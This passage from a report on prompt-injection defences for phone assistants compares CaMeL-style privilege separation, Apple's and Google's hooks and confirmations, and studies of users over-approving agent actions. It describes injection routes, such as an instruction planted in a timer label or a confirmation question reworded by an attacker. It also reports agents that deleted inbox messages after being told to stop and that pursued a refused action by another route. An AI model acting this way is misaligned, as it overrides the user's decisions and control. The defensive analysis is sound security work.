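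Policies are less useful here because a tap has no fixed meaning. The same tap might close a notice or transfer money, depending on what is under it. Android's view hierarchy, which lists the buttons on the screen, might help software tell the difference, but Wu and colleagues found that a malicious app could tamper with that list too.

The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the whole history back to the planning model at every step. Adding a second model to check the screen raised the CaMeL version's token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

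### Whether a phone can afford it

The same model can do both the planning and the reading. *ToolFence* used one model for both in its tests of CaMeL, and a phone could do the same with its shared model, as long as the software kept the two contexts apart. This would need little extra storage, so the added time is the more serious drawback.

*On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction* (2026) reports that, on a mobile device, a model with 2 billion parameters generated 32 to 36 tokens a second, and one with 0.6 billion generated 78 to 83. As a rough estimate, if a line of code takes about ten tokens, the larger model would write the three-line program for Bob in about a second, an average AgentDojo program in about 15 seconds and a 213-line program for operating the screen in about a minute. These times exclude processing the instructions and tool descriptions, and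 any rewriting after errors. Extracting a street address would add about a second of writing, plus the time to process Alice's message.

A short wait might be acceptable, but a small model may not write good enough programs. Foerster and colleagues found that results depended mainly on the planning model. When they changed only the model that read the screen, success over five attempts stayed between 65.0% and 68.3%, even though one of these models had just 7 billion parameters.

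That suggests a design in which a large cloud model could write the program from the user's request, and a small model on the phone could read Alice's message. The cloud model would receive the user's request to send Bob an address, but not the message or the address itself. Willison describes this as a privacy benefit of CaMeL, and Foerster and colleagues suggest the same division for agents that operate a screen. It wouldn't work for tasks that require the cloud model to see what the phone's model has read.

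No one seems to have published timings of CaMeL or another dual-model defence on a phone. The closest experiment is in *CORE* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025), which combines a cloud model with a local one to operate Android apps. The local model reads the whole screen and sends the cloud model only the parts that seem relevant. In one set of tasks, this reduced the screen elements sent to the cloud by 55.6%, while the success rate fell by 4.9 percentage points. *CORE* protects privacy but doesn't prevent injections, because the cloud model still reads text from the screen before choosing an action. *CORE* also calls the local model several times at each step, whereas CaMeL would need it only once to find the address in Alice's message.

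Separating programs in hardware adds much less overhead, but solves a different problem. *AgenTEE* (2026) put an agent and its model in separate protected areas of a device, which added less than 5.15% to the response time. This shields both from a hostile operating system, but it doesn't stop the model from following an injection in a message that the agent legitimately passes to it.

Many phone features need only one pass. A model that summarises notifications or suggests replies can work without tools, so the phone maker only has to withhold them and treat the output as untrusted. For simple commands, the developer can write programs in advance, and the model can fill in details such as Bob's name from the user's request. A second pass is needed only when a request combines a stranger's text with an action. For a task as short as sending Bob an address, it would probably add a few seconds.

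## Permissions and confirmations in phone operating systems

App permissions don't stop prompt injection, because the assistant already has the permission the attacker wants to use. If the user lets an assistant send messages, the phone will allow it to send one whether the instruction came from the user or was planted by an attacker in a message the assistant read.

An ordinary permission depends on only two things:

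allowed = f(app, resource)

To stop an injection, the check would also need to know whose text led to the action:

allowed = f(app, resource, source of the instruction)

The operating system can identify the app making a request and the access it is requesting, but a tool call looks the same whether the user or an injected prompt caused it. Systems such as CaMeL record where data came from, which ordinary permissions do not.

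Taking permissions away limits the damage, and *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026) explains how to do this on an iPhone. But *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) points out that Siri needs deep access to personal data to run errands across apps. If Siri can't read the user's email, it can't leak it, but it also can't find a hotel booking in it.

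A developer can also give the model less access than the app has. Google's *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* suggests that an app with permission to read every contact should offer the model only a tool that finds one contact by name. An injection could then no longer make the model fetch the whole list at once, though it could make the model try common names one after another unless the software limited the number of searches. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* adds that the model should act with the user's permissions instead of an administrator's. This protects other people's data, but an injection could still make the model send the user's bank statement to a stranger, because the user has permission to do that.

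### Apple's tea-party app

Apple's talk on securing apps, session 347 at its June 2026 developer conference, uses the fictional tea app from an earlier section as its example. The developer starts by listing everything that enters the model's context: the instructions, the user's request, past orders, saved recipes, calendar events and friends' posts. Apple marks only the calendar events and posts as untrusted. The saved recipes may also be untrusted, because friends can send each other recipes in the app.

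Next, the developer lists what an attacker could do with each tool. The public feed tool is especially risky because it both publishes a message and fetches new posts, so one call can leak private data and bring more untrusted text into the context.

The lists don't block anything, but they show where the app needs controls. Apple recommends deterministic controls as the baseline because developers can audit them more easily. It explicitly calls delimiters probabilistic. The other labels here follow from how each control works:

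| Control | Type | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Code that checks each tool call | deterministic | the developer writes too weak a rule |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | probabilistic | the model follows the text anyway |
| Removal of personal data from the context | deterministic for data the software recognises | the software misses some |
| Confirmation based on an action's risk | deterministic once the system decides to ask | the system rates the risk too low, or the user approves a harmful action |
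| Unlocking the phone before risky actions | deterministic | the user has already unlocked it |

Apple's `onToolCall` hook lets developers check tool calls by running their own code after the model requests a tool and before the tool starts. If that code reports an error, the tool doesn't run. Apple's sample code asks the user to confirm every tea order and allows all other tool calls.

An injection could therefore still make the sample app publish private information without asking the user. A developer could prevent that with a stricter rule in the same hook, such as blocking public posts once the context contains a calendar event or a friend's post. That would be a simple form of privilege separation that doesn't require a second model.

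A written instruction to the model is much weaker than a hook. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only more text in the model's context, whereas a hook could have held back each deletion until she answered.

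Another hook, `historyTransform`, rewrites the context each time the model is about to read it. Apple's sample uses it to put delimiters around posts from the public feed. The code changes only the feed tool's results, so calendar data stays unmarked even though Apple listed it as untrusted. The changes last for only one pass through the model, so the code must repeat them each time.

The same hook can replace personal data with a placeholder. An injection can't leak a home address that the model never received, but the model can't use the address either. Ordinary software would have to add the address to a tea order after the model had chosen the tea. The hook has to recognise personal data to replace it, and might miss a phone number written out in words.

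### An instruction hidden in a timer

These hooks are for developers who build their own agents. An app that works with Siri instead offers it a set of actions, and Apple's system decides when to ask the user for confirmation. If an action follows one of Apple's standard types, such as deleting photos, the system automatically gives it a risk level based on its side effects. Before Siri runs the action, the system combines that level with information about the current situation. If the combined risk is high, it asks the user to confirm, and a refusal blocks the action. Apple keeps the risk levels internal, so developers can't predict exactly when Siri will ask.

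Apple uses the tea app's brewing timer to explain why a fixed risk level isn't enough. Setting a timer seems harmless, but Apple's standard timer action accepts a label, and the model writes that label:

1. The assistant reads an invitation that contains an injection.
2. The injection makes it set a timer and write an instruction in the label.
3. Later, in a new conversation, the user asks which timers are running.
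4. The label enters the new context, where the model may follow the instruction.

Starting with an empty context doesn't remove the attacker's text, because it is stored in the timer's label. The user's second request doesn't involve a stranger's message, so the label may look like the user's own data. A system that tracks sources could still detect the danger, but only if it saved the source along with the timer.

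Apple's solution is to check the context when the timer is created and ask the user to confirm only if that context makes the action risky enough. The question would have to include the timer's label, because a user who hears only "Set a timer for four minutes?" has no reason to refuse.

Other actions that save free text have the same weakness. For example, one of Google's sample apps for Android developers lets an assistant create notes and list them later, so an injected note could carry an instruction into a new context.

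Apple's rules on unlocking deal with someone who picks up a locked phone and talks to Siri. Each standard action has a minimum unlocking requirement. Developers can make it stricter, but an app with a weaker requirement won't build. For custom actions, developers have to set the requirement themselves. These rules protect well against a thief without the passcode, but an injection in a message can still take effect once the owner unlocks the phone.

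All of this comes from Apple. It says it used some of the measures in Siri AI but doesn't specify which. Nobody outside Apple seems to have published a test of Siri's risk ratings or confirmations, and RSAC's attack on the on-device model didn't involve them.

### Google's controls on Android

AppFunctions, Android's counterpart to Siri's app actions, lets an assistant call functions inside other apps. Google described it as an early beta in February 2026, and Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* still calls it experimental, with access limited to a small number of apps and assistants.

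On Android, an assistant needs a special permission to call another app's functions. In the source code of e Foundation's modified version of Android, the assistant must also be on the device's list of approved callers, and the user can approve or refuse its access. But according to Google's developer reference page *AppFunctionManager*, the system grants "always allow" by default unless the app being called supports a newer form of user control. Users can change this in the settings, and Google plans to end this default in a future version of Android.

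The default matters because many users never open those settings. Even a careful user can decide only which assistant may call which app, and an injection can exploit the access the user has allowed. Google gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The assistant needs access to both apps, and Lisa's text enters the context just before the assistant calls the shopping list app. If her email contained an injection, "always allow" wouldn't stop the assistant from adding something else to the list or calling another function available to it.

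Gemini can also operate apps through the screen. According to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, it starts only when the user tells it to, works only in apps the user has allowed and is designed to ask before making a purchase. Android also shows a notification that the user can't dismiss while Gemini is working. This makes it easier to notice that Gemini is still running, but Gemini can send a message before the user looks. Google says it is still building new Android safeguards against prompt injection for these tasks.

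For Gemini more generally, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists five layers of defence, in addition to training the model to resist injections:

| Layer | What it does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Content classifiers | look for malicious instructions in emails and files, and filter them out | probabilistic |
| Security reminders | surround the content with instructions to keep to the user's task | probabilistic |
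| Link and image filtering | removes suspicious links and refuses to display external images | deterministic, but the list of suspicious links may be incomplete |
| User confirmation | asks before certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event | deterministic |
| Security notices | tell the user when a defence has acted | no effect on the attack |

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also counts rules on combining tools as deterministic. Google can respond to a new attack by editing these rules in a configuration, which is faster than retraining a model. Google calls its mix of fixed controls and model-based defences a hybrid approach. Apple gives similar advice but puts more emphasis on starting with the fixed controls.

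Gavish reports that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful but doesn't give the success rates. The post's only percentage is a 75% increase in the production of artificial training data. It measures how fast Google can prepare for attacks and is little help in judging how many still succeed. However, outside researchers have tested parts of Gemini's defences, including its confirmations.

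### What a "yes" should mean

Google classifies confirmation as deterministic, and the rule seems to have worked as designed in Yair's notification attack. Gemini opened the window only after the user said yes, but the user was answering a different question. Ordinary code can guarantee that the user answered, but not that they understood the question.

The weakness was that the model wrote the question, and an attacker could influence the model. SafeBreach advises developers to track every channel between the assistant and the user, including output that the user may not notice. A safer design would also take the wording away from the model:

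1. The model requests an action, and ordinary software stores the exact request.
2. The operating system fills in a fixed question using the details of that request.
3. It shows or reads out the whole question in the user's language, without any text from the model before or after it.
4. If the user agrees, the software runs the stored request. If any detail changes, it asks again.

This would have defeated the window trick, since the system would have asked only whether to open the window. Some details still come from the model, so the software should display them as quoted text. Otherwise, an attacker could write a message that looked like part of the system's question.

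The confirmation question also has to include whatever an attacker might have changed. If the assistant is about to answer the coach, it should ask "Send 'YES' to Coach, number ending 482?" rather than "Shall I go ahead?", so that the user can check the action, the text and the recipient. The number is needed because, according to RSAC's researchers, an injection could save an attacker's number under a name such as "mom". A question about deleting photos should show the photos, and one about opening a link should show any personal data in the address.

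Apple's sample for tea orders shows how easily a developer could leave the details out of a confirmation. The code that asks the user to confirm receives no details of the order, so it can ask only a general question. Apple tells developers to replace this code with their own, but a developer who kept its structure couldn't show the user that an injection had changed one packet of tea to fifty. Google's example for Gemini is better. When a user asks it to delete all of Saturday's events, Gemini lists the three it found before asking for confirmation.

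*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, recommends showing whether the user can undo an action. A phone could then save its strongest warnings for actions such as transferring money. It could add a calendar entry without asking first, because the user can reverse a mistake.

Speech makes confirmation harder. Most drivers would be annoyed if an assistant read out a long email before sending it, but a short summary could leave out the sentence an attacker had added. For actions that the user can't undo, an assistant could wait until the user can look at the screen. It could also ask for a specific answer, such as "send it", because people say "yes" and "thanks" for many other reasons.

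### When people approve too much

Even a clear confirmation question is useful only if the user reads it, and people tend to pay less attention to something the more often it appears, which is called habituation. Suppose an assistant asks for confirmation 20 times a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an injection. On average, the user would see a malicious request once every 500 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones, and would easily miss it.

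*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, automatic approval was on, which some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of questions in a session. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, usually because it showed a technical command instead of its effect on the files. The two groups overlap slightly. Because every report involved damage, the figures don't show how often people approve harmful actions overall.

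Yan ran a more direct test with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model reviewed the actions automatically. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could set each to "allow", "ask" or "never".

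Setting rules reduced the number of questions from 18 to an average of 10.9, but it let more unwanted actions through. Yan found that the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the group that set rules than in the group that decided every time (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was 14.5 points lower than with the automatic reviewer.

This happened because people rarely used the rules to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, the user had approved 133. The 140 rules correspond to 35 people, who had 245 chances to block an unwanted action, so about 60% went through. By the same calculation, people who decided each time let through about 40%.

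The agent produced these actions itself, without an attacker trying to disguise them, so users might catch injected actions more or less often. The participants also had no real money or messages at stake, which may have made them less careful. A single simulated day can't show how people would behave after months of confirmation requests. But the results are evidence against assuming that users will catch most bad actions if the phone asks for confirmation.

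Past approvals may also be a poor guide to what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, so an assistant that learned from it might grant itself more freedom than the user intended. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One person in that study refused several, but the agent continued by another route. This could also happen with Apple's hook, because a blocked tool call returns control to the model, which can try a different tool. To prevent it, the developer's rule would have to cover every tool that could produce the same result.

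Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, looked for systems that avoid these problems. They reviewed 21 proposals and found none that fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement. They also tried five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, none of them a phone assistant. These agents mostly offered either frequent permission questions or an automatic reviewer that gave users little visibility or control. The researchers found no way to set permission rules for ChatGPT's browser agent.

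The European Commission has issued final measures that require Android to give other companies' assistants deeper access to the phone. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, object that the measures let users give any app control of the screen, even one that hasn't passed a security review. They argue that this leaves tired users to judge the risk. Both work for Google, which has a commercial interest in limiting rivals to Gemini. Yan's results support their concern about relying on users' approval, but not their claim that Google should have the final say. The measures also allow independent organisations to certify assistants, which could protect users without giving a competitor the final say.
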